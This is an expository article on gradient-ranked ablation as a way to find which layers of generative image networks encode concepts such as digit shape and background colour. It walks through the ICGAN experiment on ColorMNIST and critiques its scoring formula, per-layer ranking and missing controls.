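# Locating concept information across layers of generative networks by gradient-ranked ablation

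## What does it mean for a layer to encode a concept?

Gradient-ranked ablation is a method for finding which layers of a generative neural network hold the information for something visible in its output, such as the shape of a digit or the colour of a background. A researcher uses derivatives to find the parts of each layer to which the concept is most sensitive, switches those parts off, and compares the new output with the old. *Information Compensation for Deep Conditional Generative Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure for a small network that draws coloured digits, and its steps recur in later work on larger image generators and on language models. Researchers usually report their findings in the form "layer L encodes concept C", which can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others.

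### A small image generator

A generator is a network that turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into an output, here an image, through a series of layers. The digit generator of Wang and colleagues takes a latent code of 100 numbers and produces a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels. Ten of the numbers select the digit, three set the background colour, and the other 87 are random noise, which allows images of the same digit on the same colour to differ. Given the code for "seven" and "red", a well-trained generator produces an image of a 7 on a red background.

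Convolutional layers sit between the code and the image. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) described a simple design in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. An initial step projects a code of 100 numbers onto a stack of many small grids, and four convolutions then enlarge the grids step by step into an image of 64 by 64 pixels. A convolutional layer slides small windows of weights over the grids it receives and writes a weighted sum at each position, which produces a new stack of grids. Each grid in the stack is a channel (or feature map), and the numbers in it are activations. Wang and colleagues, however, call a whole channel an "activation", and other authors call it a "unit".

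Both generators are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced training a generator to fool a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real or generated. GANs no longer lead image generation, because diffusion and related models follow written prompts better. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that industry still uses GANs because they are fast and their latent code gives fine control.

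The first of two operations on channels used below is taking a gradient. Suppose some number measures how much of the 7 is visible in the image. The gradient of that number with respect to an activation is the rate at which the number changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes this rate for every activation in a single backward pass. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) used derivatives of this sort to measure how sensitive an image classifier's "zebra" output is to stripes, after first defining "striped" with a set of example pictures. A concept is a property of the output that people can name and mark, so any such measurement needs someone to mark it first.

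The other operation is suppression, also called ablation. If $r$ is the activations of one layer and $f$ is the function computed by all the later layers, the image is $x = f(r)$. The channels of $r$ are divided into a chosen set $r_U$ and the rest, $r_{\bar U}$. Suppression replaces the chosen channels with a fixed value, usually zero, and runs the later layers as before. With zero, the new image is $x_a = f(0, r_{\bar U})$. In the theory of causal models this is a hard intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant.

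### Presence, use and exclusive location

An early suppression experiment by Radford and colleagues, on a generator of bedroom images, helps distinguish the possible claims about what a layer encodes. They drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated bedrooms. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations of one late layer whether a spot lay on a window. The classifier gave a positive weight to 200 channels. Radford and colleagues dropped all 200 and generated new rooms. Most of these rooms had no windows and showed other objects in their place.

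The classifier tests *presence*, the claim that C can be read from L's activations, and dropping the channels tests *use*, the claim that changing L's activations changes C in the output. Neither step tests *exclusive location*, the claim that this is true only of L. Radford and colleagues intervened at one layer, and dropping channels in another layer might have removed the windows just as well.

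Information is often present in a network but not used, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the distinction between presence and use one of their five principles for research on the inner workings of networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Huang and Chang (2025) give a clear example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to count objects. They tested presence with probes, small classifiers that try to predict the count from the activations at one patch. They tested use with activation patching, copying an activation from a run on one image into a run on another and checking whether the predicted count changed accordingly. In the final layers, probes on object patches predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations didn't change the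 network's prediction. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but patching did change the prediction. The two methods would therefore give different answers about which layer encodes the count.

However, an intervention can fail even when the model uses the information being tested. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that, in language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt, probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but moving the activation at any single position to another prompt transferred the task 0% of the time. Moving the activations at nearly all positions together did transfer the task, so the models used the information even though intervening at one position was not enough to show it.

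If zeroing a component reliably damages a behaviour, the component is necessary for that behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that this does not establish what information the component carries or why the model needs it. For example, if zeroing some channels of the digit generator turns the 7 into a smear, those channels may have held the shape of the 7 or something more general that every digit needs, such as the contrast between stroke and background.

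Claiming that a concept is located only in layer L requires still more evidence, because it is also a claim about every other layer. Even within one layer, the result of a single suppression has more than one possible explanation. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) points out that, in language models, switching off one unit cannot distinguish a concept that many units compute in duplicate from one that is spread across many units and not located in any one of them. The same ambiguity arises between layers, so a layer whose suppression changes nothing may still hold one of several copies of the concept.

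### Why presence is trivial in a plain chain

For one large class of generators, we can tell from the architecture alone whether information about a concept is present in a layer. In the GANs of Goodfellow and colleagues, the noise enters only at the first layer, and each later layer receives only the output of the layer before it. In such a generator, which we call a plain chain, everything that distinguishes one image from another has to pass through every layer.

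Take the red 7 again. The third layer computes its activations from those of the second layer and from its own weights, and the weights are the same for every image the generator draws. If the activations of the second layer did not settle that this background is red and not green, no later layer would have anywhere to get the red from. In symbols, let $r_k$ be the activations of layer $k$ and $f_k$ the remaining layers, so that $x = f_k(r_k)$, and let $c(x)$ be the label that a person would give the image, such as "red". Then

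$$c(x) = c(f_k(r_k)),$$

which is a function of $r_k$ alone. A perfect reader of the concept therefore exists at every layer: run the rest of the generator and look at the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, a study of how GANs represent objects, begin from this observation. The question they ask is "not whether information about c is present in r", since it must be, but how the layer holds it. In particular, they ask whether the layer's channels divide into a set on which the object mainly depends and a remainder to which it is insensitive.

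Work on other networks had reached a similar point. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, started from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. A chain of layers can lose information about its input and can never add any. Yet when Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, its error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last stage measured. The information had been there all along, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion beside the same lion as a dump of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, and only the photograph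 would help a person who had to run.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached a harsher conclusion about language models. If a model never gives two sentences the same activations, which is a mild assumption, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They therefore doubted whether probing for this information was well-founded, and thought that justifying it would require a proper definition of how easy the information is to extract. *Before the Choice* (2026) restates the aim of such research as finding out how a model organises the information and whether it uses it, since the complete input already constrains the later activations.

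Probes are therefore still useful in a generator, but they show where the format of information changes rather than where the information first appears. For example, if a linear probe can decode the background colour at layer 5 but not at layer 2, the colour has become linearly decodable between those layers.

The same reasoning settles two other claims about whole layers, that a layer is used for a concept and that it is the concept's only location. If we copy all the activations of one layer from a run that draws a green 3 into a run that is drawing the red 7, every later layer computes what it computed for the green 3, and the network draws a green 3. This happens whichever layer we copy. In a plain chain, every layer is therefore used for every concept, and no layer can be the only location of any concept. Only a claim about part of a layer can be informative, such as the claim that forty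 particular channels carry the colour and the others do not.

### Latent injection

Many later generators use latent injection, which means feeding the latent code or a text prompt directly into later layers, as well as or instead of at the front. The clearest case is StyleGAN, the face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They removed the usual input layer. Every image starts from the same learned block of numbers, and a small network transforms the latent code before it enters at each convolutional layer. That layer normalises each channel to zero mean and unit variance, then multiplies it by one number and adds another, both computed from the code. Because the normalisation wipes out the previous scale and shift, each injection controls one convolution before the next injection overrides it.

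Wang and colleagues adopted the side route and changed two things about it. Their generator keeps the input at the front, on the grounds that the front is where the code can best settle the content of the image, and it omits the normalisation. Each channel $x_i$ becomes

$$\alpha(z)\cdot x_i + \beta(z),$$

where the network learns to compute $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the latent code $z$. They hoped that each layer could then concentrate on one aspect of the image, much as a painter fixes the composition before worrying about colour. Injection is also routine outside GANs. Wu and colleagues list several ways in which current text-to-image systems route a prompt into the body of the network, among them cross-attention, by which a layer draws on the words of the prompt directly.

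With injection, the image is $x = f_k(r_k, z)$, which depends on $z$ as well as on the layer's activations $r_k$. The argument from the plain chain fails because it needs the image to be a function of $r_k$ alone. A late layer of the digit generator can get the red background from $\beta(z)$ whatever the earlier layers did, so the early layers need not carry the colour.

In the generator of Wang and colleagues, the whole code enters at the front as well as at later layers, so the second layer's activations could still determine the colour even if no later layer relied on them for it. A powerful enough probe might then recover the colour from those activations. With injection, whether a layer contains information about a concept has to be tested, and the distinction between containing that information and later layers using it is sharper than in a plain chain of layers. StyleGAN also provides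 a stricter case, because Karras and colleagues add fresh random noise at every layer. The noise affects details such as the placement of single hairs, and a layer's activations cannot reflect noise that is added later.

Whole-layer interventions also become informative. Karras and colleagues generated faces using one latent code up to a certain layer and a second code after it, which is equivalent to copying that layer's activations from a run with the first code into a run with the second. In a plain chain of layers, this would reproduce the first face exactly. In StyleGAN, when the second code controlled only the late layers, from a resolution of 64 by 64 upwards, the result kept the pose and features of the first face but took its colour scheme and fine texture mainly from the second, so the early layers had evidently not fixed the colours. They had encouraged this separation by using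 two codes for some of the images during training, so other generators with injection may separate these properties less clearly across layers.

Researchers use gradient-ranked ablation to look for such divisions at the level of channels. They mark a chosen concept in the generated image and score every channel using the gradient of a loss built from that mark. They then rank the channels within each layer and suppress the top fraction (a tenth for Wang and colleagues), either in one layer at a time or in a growing set of layers. Finally, they compare the new image with the one the same latent code produced before suppression.

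## How does a gradient score rank the channels of a layer?

Wang and colleagues score each channel of their digit generator by how strongly it affects the digit in one generated image. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Generate an image from a latent code, for example a white 7 on a red background.
2. Mark the region of the concept, here the pixels of the digit.
3. Copy the image and set the marked pixels to zero in the copy.
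4. Compute a loss, a single number that measures the difference between the image and the copy.
5. Backpropagate the loss to every activation in every layer.
6. Average the gradients over the positions of each channel and take the absolute value of the average.
7. Rank the channels within each layer by this score and select the top 10% for suppression.

Only the second step needs outside knowledge of the concept. On a plain background, colour alone separates the digit from its surroundings. For more complex scenes, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the kind of object it shows.

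The method's main advantage is speed, because one backward pass scores every channel. The direct alternative is to remove each channel in turn and record what changes. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, did this for all 4,224 channels of VGG-16, an image classifier. They were studying pruning, which removes the least useful parts of a network to make it faster, and they thought the direct test took too much computation for regular use.

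The sixth step is equation 7 in the paper by Wang and colleagues:

$$\text{gradScore}_{i,l} = \left| \frac{\sum_{m \in w} \sum_{n \in h} \text{grad}_{i,l,m,n}}{w \cdot h} \right|$$

Here $l$ is the layer number and $i$ is the channel number within that layer. Each channel is a grid of width $w$ and height $h$, and $m$ and $n$ give a position on it. The term $\text{grad}_{i,l,m,n}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation at that position. The sums and the division average the gradients over the grid, and the vertical bars remove the sign.

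The average gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to raising or lowering the whole channel evenly. If we add the same tiny amount $\delta$ to every activation in the channel, the loss changes by about $\delta$ times the sum of the gradients. Suppression lowers each activation by its own value, so the amount varies across the channel. This is why many other scores multiply the gradient by the activation.

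Because the score drops the sign, a channel that brightens the digit can score as high as one that darkens it. This suits the purpose, since suppressing either channel would change the digit. The equation doesn't sum over images, so the ranking applies only to a single image, and another image of a 7 might produce a different ranking.

### What the loss measures

Wang and colleagues do not write out their loss. They describe setting the digit region to zero and then backpropagating "this loss". The natural reading is half the squared difference between the image and its masked copy. Let $x_p$ be the value of pixel $p$ in one of the three colours, $M$ the marked region, and $\tilde{x}$ the masked copy, which we hold fixed. Then

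$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_p (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_p} = x_p - \tilde{x}_p = \begin{cases} x_p & \text{if } p \in M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Outside the digit, the copy equals the image, so the gradient is zero. Inside the digit, the copy is zero, so the gradient equals the pixel's own value. Backpropagation then multiplies these values by the effect of each activation on each pixel. If $a_{i,l,m,n}$ is the activation at one position of one channel, its gradient is

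$$\text{grad}_{i,l,m,n} = \sum_{p \in M} x_p \, \frac{\partial x_p}{\partial a_{i,l,m,n}}.$$

Bright pixels therefore dominate the score. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white pixel in the middle of the stroke has a weight of 1, and a dark grey pixel at its edge might have a weight of 0.2. A channel that adjusts the edges of the digit can score lower than one that adjusts the middle of the stroke, although the edges define the shape. A black digit would be identical to its masked copy, so every channel would score zero. Some generators instead use pixel values from −1 to 1, where zero is a medium grey, so black and white pixels have equally large weights with opposite signs.

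Background pixels have no weight in the score, so a channel that affects only the red background scores zero, however large its effect. To find the channels that affect the background, a researcher would have to mark the background and compute a second set of scores. A channel that changes both the digit and the background can still reach the top of the ranking, because its effect on the background does not lower its score. The top 10% are therefore the channels with the largest scores for the digit's pixels, and some of them may affect the rest of the image just as much.

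This loss also measures how bright the marked pixels are, not whether they form a particular digit. Suppose the image shows a 3, and raising some channel would add the strokes on the left that turn it into an 8. Those strokes would appear outside the marked region, where the gradient is zero, so the channel could score close to zero even though it can change one digit into another.

Other losses would also fit the paper's description. For example, the plain sum of the pixel values in the region would weight every marked pixel equally, bright or dark, and might rank the channels differently.

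### How opposite signs cancel

Equation 7 averages the gradients before removing the sign, and this order also affects the ranking. For an example layer with three channels, each a 2 by 2 grid of positions, the table compares the score from equation 7 with two alternatives that remove the sign at each position before averaging.

| Channel | Gradients at the four positions | Equation 7 | Average of absolute values | Average of squares |
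|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

Channel A has the largest gradient at every position, but equation 7 ranks it last because its positive and negative gradients add up to zero. If we suppressed only one channel, equation 7 would select channel B, while both alternatives would select channel A. The alternatives rank the other two channels differently, because squaring gives more weight to the single large gradient in channel C than to the four small ones in channel B.

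Gradients at different positions can cancel in an image generator. Convolutions work on small neighbourhoods, so an activation at the top of a grid mostly affects the top of the image. Raising one channel might brighten the horizontal bar of the 7 and darken its stem. The gradients at the top and bottom of the grid would then have opposite signs, and the channel would score close to zero. A channel that slightly brightens the whole digit would score higher. Equation 7 therefore favours channels that affect the digit evenly over channels that affect its parts differently, which is a drawback when the concept is the digit's shape.

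*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) had already averaged gradients over positions to show which parts of a picture led an image classifier to its answer. The method computes the gradient of the classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to the channels of a late layer. It averages the gradients over each channel's positions, as in equation 7, but keeps the sign. It then adds the channels together, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values in the result to zero. This leaves a heat map of the places that support the answer "dog". The sign matters here because a negative value probably belongs to some other object in the picture.

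The averaging step is a known weakness of Grad-CAM as well. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that averaging discards any change of sign or size between positions, so the heat map can highlight places that the classifier did not use. HiResCAM instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient. Draelos and Carin also identify that averaging loses nothing in classifiers that average each channel of the last convolutional layer into one number and then apply a single layer of weights, because the gradient is the same at every position of a channel. An image generator has no such final step. Different positions produce different parts of the picture, and the mask covers only some of them, so the gradients will usually vary across a channel.

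Scores that rank channels for other purposes take the absolute value at different steps. The pruning score of Molchanov and colleagues takes it after averaging over positions, so positive and negative values can cancel, as in equation 7. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) looked for the small part of an image classifier that computes one chosen feature. One of their scores takes the absolute value at each position before averaging.

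The same choice arises when a researcher combines scores from many images. Sapkota and Bhattarai (2023), in *Importance Estimation with Random Gradient for Neural Network Pruning*, point out that a signed average can give a low score to a unit whose removal would change the output considerably. They therefore take absolute values or squares for each image before averaging. For gradient-ranked ablation, averaging equation 7 over many images would likewise be safer than averaging the signed gradients first, but it would not undo the cancellation within each image.

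### Why each layer has its own ranking

Wang and colleagues rank channels within each layer rather than selecting the top 10% from a single list of all the generator's channels. A single list would compare gradients from different layers, and the size of a gradient depends on things unrelated to the concept.

Multiplying all the activations of one layer by ten, and dividing the weights that the next layer applies to them by ten, leaves the generator's images unchanged but makes the gradients with respect to those activations ten times smaller. In a single list of channels from all layers, ranked by gradient, every channel of that layer would therefore fall towards the bottom, although its role has not changed.

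Backpropagation also changes the size of gradients as it moves from the output towards the input. At each layer it multiplies the gradient by the derivatives of that layer. *LAARA*, a method for fine-tuning language models, comes with a formal statement of the effect. If $g_l$ is the gradient with respect to the activations of layer $l$, *LAARA* (2026) uses a bound of the form

$$\|g_{l-1}\| \le \beta\gamma\,\|g_l\|,$$

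where $\beta$ limits the slope of the activation function and $\gamma$ limits how much the layer's weights can stretch a vector. When $\beta\gamma$ is at most 1, gradients can only shrink or keep their size on the way to earlier layers. When it is larger, the bound also allows them to grow.

Equation 7 also divides by $w \cdot h$, which doesn't affect the order of channels within a layer, because they all have the same size, but does affect the order of channels from layers of different sizes. A channel with a gradient of 3 at one position and zero elsewhere scores 0.75 on a 2 by 2 grid, about 0.06 on a 7 by 7 grid, and about 0.004 on a 28 by 28 grid.

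Pruning research gives an idea of how much these differences can distort a ranking. Molchanov and colleagues compared several scores with the true effect of removing each channel of VGG-16, which they had trained further to recognise 200 species of birds. They measured agreement with the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Their best score, which multiplies the gradient by the activation, had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true effect within single layers. Across all layers together, the correlation was only 0.14, because the raw scores placed the channels of the first layers too high. They then divided each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer,

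$$\hat{\Theta}(z_l^{(k)}) = \frac{\Theta(z_l^{(k)})}{\sqrt{\sum_j \big(\Theta(z_l^{(j)})\big)^2}},$$

where $\Theta(z_l^{(k)})$ is the raw score of channel $k$ in layer $l$. This raised the correlation across layers to 0.73 as well. The score is not the same as equation 7, but the result shows that a gradient-based score can order the channels of each layer well and still fail when the layers share one list.

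Whether raw scores are comparable across layers depends on the score. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) developed later scores that they describe as consistent across layers without analysing each layer separately. Others still normalise. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) use squared gradients to choose which language model weights to protect during fine-tuning. They call a single ranking of the raw values "flawed" because it would concentrate the protection in layers with naturally large gradients. They therefore rescale the values in each layer to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the order within the layer, and then select the top 1% of weights.

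### Large gradients without a special role

Layers with much larger gradients for a concept may not be the ones that hold it, as an experiment on class unlearning suggests. Class unlearning makes a trained classifier forget one kind of image, and some methods do this by changing only the weights with the largest gradients for that class. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether this selection matters in ResNet-18, a classifier with four main blocks of layers.

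They found that the last two blocks and the final classifying layer held about 92% of the squared gradient for the forgotten class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 81% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The gradients for the classes that the network was supposed to keep were distributed almost the same way, with about 95% and 79% in those layers. The concentration was therefore a general property of the trained network and did not show where it stored the forgotten class.

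Habbati and colleagues then froze the last block and the final layer, where most of the gradient was, and allowed changes only in the earlier layers. The network's accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, so changing the network's answers didn't require changing the layers with the largest gradients. The study covers only weight gradients in one kind of classifier, and they don't claim that other networks behave the same way. A generator might well distribute its gradients differently, but the experiment shows that the size of a gradient alone is poor evidence about where a concept is.

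Habbati and colleagues also tested whether the weights selected for one class were specific to it. Each selection covered half of the network's weights. The selections for two classes shared about 40% of their combined weights, whereas two random selections would share a third. They take this as a sign of weak class specificity, since selections computed from the classes to be kept overlapped just as much. The overlap is ambiguous on its own, because selections can differ between classes for good reasons or because of noise. The more convincing evidence is a direct comparison, in which random selections of the same size left the forgotten class as easy to recover from the network's activations as the gradient-based selections did.

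In related work on pruning, Sapkota and Bhattarai replaced the gradient at the network's output with random numbers, which contain no information about the correct answers. The resulting scores worked about as well as those from the true gradient for choosing which channels to remove. Apparently, some channels have a large effect on the output regardless of what is measured there. Such channels could also rank highly for a digit's shape in an image generator. Suppressing a random 10% of each layer's channels, or the top 10% for a different marked region, would help show whether the ranking identifies channels specific to the digit.

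### The cost of taking the same fraction everywhere

Ranking within layers solves the problem of scale by using only the order of the scores in each layer. Suppose one layer has ten channels with scores between 1 and 10, and another has ten channels with scores between 0.001 and 0.01. The procedure suppresses one channel in each, even if no channel in the second layer has any real influence on the digit. We therefore cannot use the ranking to judge which layer matters more, and have to compare layers by the images after suppression.

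Some of the discarded differences may be informative. In a generator with latent injection, the gradient for an early layer measures only the influence that travels through that layer's activations, and treats the latent code that enters later layers as fixed. If the later layers take the digit's shape mainly from their own injections, the gradients in the early layers will tend to be small because the information enters later. But small gradients could also come from the choice of units or the size of the grid, and equation 7 cannot separate these causes.

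Selecting a fixed fraction of channels also assumes that the important channels make up a similar share of every layer. When Molchanov and colleagues removed the channels of VGG-16 one by one, they found both important and unimportant channels in every layer, which supports selecting a few from each. But channels tended to be less important in deeper layers, so the same fraction of channels did not contribute equally to the network's performance in every layer.

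The same could be true of a concept in a generator. If 5 of the 100 channels in a layer affect the digit, suppressing the top 10 can remove all 5. If 40 channels affect it, at least 30 remain, and the digit may survive. So if a digit survives suppression in one layer, the layer may have little effect on it, or a tenth of the channels may have been too few to suppress.

Ranking within layers does not remove differences of scale between channels of the same layer either. We can multiply a single channel's activations by ten and divide the weights applied to them by ten, as we did for a whole layer. The images and the effect of suppressing the channel stay the same, but the channel's score from equation 7 drops to a tenth.

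## What did the original experiment find?

Wang and colleagues applied this ranking to their own digit generator, ICGAN (Information Compensation GAN). They wanted one part of the latent code to control the digit and another to control the background colour, with neither disturbing the other, a property known as disentanglement. As a final check, they used ablation to test whether the two kinds of information also occupy different layers. They concluded that the earlier layers encode the digit's shape and the last two encode the colour. Their pictures support a weaker conclusion, because they suppressed only channels they had selected for the digit.

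### The generator and its training

ICGAN enlarges its grids step by step with deconvolutional layers and processes them with ordinary convolutional layers. Wang and colleagues expected the enlargement to lose some of the information in the latent code, so they added the Information Compensation Connection, a direct path from the code to every layer. It is the latent injection that scales each channel by $\alpha(z)$ and shifts it by $\beta(z)$.

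The formula makes it easier for later layers to change colour than shape. The scale and the shift are the same at every position of a channel, so they can't draw the stem of a 7 in one place without changing the rest of the image. They can only strengthen or weaken patterns that earlier layers laid out. But a flat background needs no pattern, so if a late channel adds red to every pixel, a larger shift makes the whole image redder.

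Giving a generator a digit code does not ensure that it uses the code. *InfoGAN* (2016) points out that an ordinary GAN can ignore such a code and produce the same range of images whatever its value. The InfoGAN method therefore rewards mutual information between the code and the image, which is high when a network can work out the code from the image alone. Wang and colleagues adopted this method for ICGAN. If $c$ is a part of the code and $\hat{c}$ is the network's guess, the total loss is

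$$L_{total} = L_{adv} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \log \hat{c}_i + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2.$$

The term $L_{adv}$ is the usual adversarial loss, which trains the generator against the discriminator. The middle term penalises wrong guesses about the $K = 10$ digit numbers in the code. The last term does the same for the $n = 3$ colour numbers, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two penalties. The training is unsupervised because it needs no labels for the real images. It doesn't force the code's third digit number to produce a 3, so Wang and colleagues had to match codes to digits after training.

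They trained ICGAN on ColorMNIST, which they made from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each image shows a digit on one of 100 background hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel at full saturation and brightness. ColorMNIST has about 108,500 training images and 18,100 test images.

### How well the code controls digit and colour

To measure control of the digit, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 images at a time and ran them through a separate classifier, which was over 99.4% accurate on test images. The classifier could label each image as one of the ten digits, a flat colour without a digit, or random noise. Without the last two labels, it would have to assign a digit even to images with no recognisable digit, and might match the intended one by luck.

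For the colour, they varied the three colour numbers gradually and measured the hue in four patches around the digit. They then compared the resulting sequence of hues with a standard colour wheel. An unsupervised generator can start anywhere on the wheel and go round it in either direction, so they first rotated or flipped the sequence to get the best match. For a measured hue $A_2$ and a standard hue $A_1$, the error is

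$$\left(180^\circ - \big|\,|A_1 - A_2| - 180^\circ\,\big|\right)^2,$$

which is the square of the shortest distance round the wheel. Hues of 350° and 10°, for example, are 20° apart and not 340°.

The table gives the results, along with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely the generated images resemble the real ones as a group. Lower is better for both FID and the hue error.

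| Generator | Digit accuracy | Mean squared hue error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICGAN | 0.903 | 0.0001 | 0.081 |
| ICGAN without the connection | 0.685 | 0.0312 | 0.116 |
| StyleGAN | 0.792 | 0.0003 | 0.093 |
| InfoGAN | 0.153 | not reported | 0.413 |
| InfoGAN trained with labels | 0.973 | 0.0168 | not reported |
| Hues in random order | – | 0.0319 | – |

ICGAN had the best digit accuracy of the unsupervised generators. StyleGAN often mixed up 4, 8 and 9. The unsupervised InfoGAN barely beat the 10% expected from guessing, because it tended to use the ten digit codes for ten ranges of colour. Wang and colleagues say that some other setting might have made InfoGAN work, but they did not find one without adding labels. With labels, InfoGAN controlled the digit better than ICGAN but the colour much worse.

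ICGAN and StyleGAN were both accurate on hue. The paper also gives the hue errors in degrees, but those figures are the squared errors multiplied by 360. If hue was measured as a fraction of a full circle, the square roots of the squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 4° for ICGAN and 6° for StyleGAN.

ICGAN without the connection had almost the same hue error as a random order of hues, so its colour numbers had practically no orderly effect on the background. The missing connection could explain this, but this variant also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel according to its average and spread over a batch of images. Wang and colleagues' results cannot separate the effects of these two changes. The comparison with StyleGAN has a similar problem, because ICGAN both feeds the code in at the front and leaves out StyleGAN's normalisation.

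Good control of the output doesn't show where a generator stores information about each concept. A generator could respond perfectly to separate codes for digit and colour while using the same channels for both in every layer.

### What suppression changed

Wang and colleagues first suppressed the top 10% of channels in one layer at a time. They then did so cumulatively, starting at the front of the generator and adding one layer after another.

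In both versions, suppression in the earlier layers affected the digit's shape, but the background colour changed only when suppression reached the last two layers. The background kept its colour even when the top 10% was suppressed in all of the first five layers together. Suppression in any single layer was not enough to remove the digit, which Wang and colleagues contrast with the generators in *GAN Dissection*, where suppressing channels in one layer could remove an object.

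They also ran the ablation on the InfoGAN trained with labels and show the images beside those from ICGAN. In their reading, ICGAN separates shape and colour into different layers, whereas InfoGAN mixes them, even though it had labels and higher digit accuracy. They conclude that ICGAN "learns to use IC-Connection to encode different information in different layers".

This interpretation is plausible because it fits the formula, which makes colour easy to add late and shape hard to add late, and it fits what Karras and colleagues saw when they switched latent codes partway through StyleGAN. The accumulative result also supports it. Suppressing a tenth of the channels in five successive layers is a considerable disturbance, yet the background did not change, as it should have if the channels that most affect the digit had also been essential for the colour. In these images, then, the colour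 did not depend on the early channels with the highest scores for the digit. This is evidence of disentanglement among channels, the paper's main subject.

### Why the background result is weaker than it looks

The evidence that the last two layers encode the colour is indirect, because Wang and colleagues ranked channels for the digit, not the background, and then looked at what else changed.

Suppose an early layer has 100 channels, of which 30 affect only the digit, 20 affect only the background colour, and 50 affect neither. The 20 colour channels do not influence the marked pixels, so they score zero. The top 10% therefore all come from the 30 digit channels, and ablating them leaves the background intact, but suppressing the colour channels might have turned the red background black. Accumulative ablation has the same problem, because it also misses the colour channels in each layer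 it adds. The colour could therefore survive even if early layers carry it and later layers rely on them for it.

Near the output, the opposite error can occur, where the score is too high. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of a channel. For example, a channel just before the final convolution might be active only on the background, where it adds red. Its activations over the digit are zero, but raising them would make the digit redder, so their gradients are not zero. The channel can therefore get the same score as one with the same weights that is active only on the digit. But suppression removes only existing activations, so suppressing this channel changes the background and leaves most of the digit as it was.

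Later layers can stop a change to a colour channel in an early layer from reaching the digit, but little or nothing can stop a change made just before the output. The ranking may therefore miss colour channels in the early layers and select them in the last ones. A generator that carried the colour through all its layers could then produce much the same pictures as ICGAN. Whether this happened in ICGAN is unknown, but the published test could not have ruled it out.

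### What a mask of the background would add

Ranking the channels for the background pixels and suppressing the top 10% in the first five layers would test the claim directly. If Wang and colleagues are right, the colour should not change. If it does, the network also uses the early layers for the colour, and the original result came from the choice of channels. Using the same ranking in the last two layers would show whether suppression can change the colour without damaging the digit.

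Setting the marked pixels to zero, as Wang and colleagues did for the digit, would work poorly for a background. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pure red pixel has red, green and blue values of 1, 0 and 0. In the black copy all three are 0, so under the squared-difference loss only the red value has a gradient. A channel that could turn the background yellow by adding green would score zero. Recolouring the background in the copy, for example to pure green (0, 1, 0), would work better. The differences are then 1 for red and −1 for green, so channels that affect either colour can score highly.

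Multiplying each gradient by its activation before averaging would help correct the error near the output, because positions with zero activation would then add nothing to the score. A background mask would not correct this error, because the gradient would still not reflect where a channel is active.

### Missing measurements and controls

Wang and colleagues present the ablation results as pictures of a few digits. They do not report how often suppression made a digit unrecognisable or how much it changed the hue, although they already had the tools to measure both. They could have used their classifier to count how many of 1,000 images still showed the intended digit after suppression in each layer, and its flat-colour output to identify images from which the digit had disappeared. They could have used their hue measurement to report the change in the background in degrees. These numbers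 would let a reader distinguish a layer with no effect on the colour from one with an effect too small to see in a figure.

They also don't report a control in which randomly chosen channels are suppressed. This control matters most in the last two layers, where almost any channel contributes directly to the colour of the pixels. If suppressing a random tenth of those channels changed the background as much as suppressing the top-ranked tenth did, the result would reflect the layers' closeness to the output and provide little evidence about the ranking.

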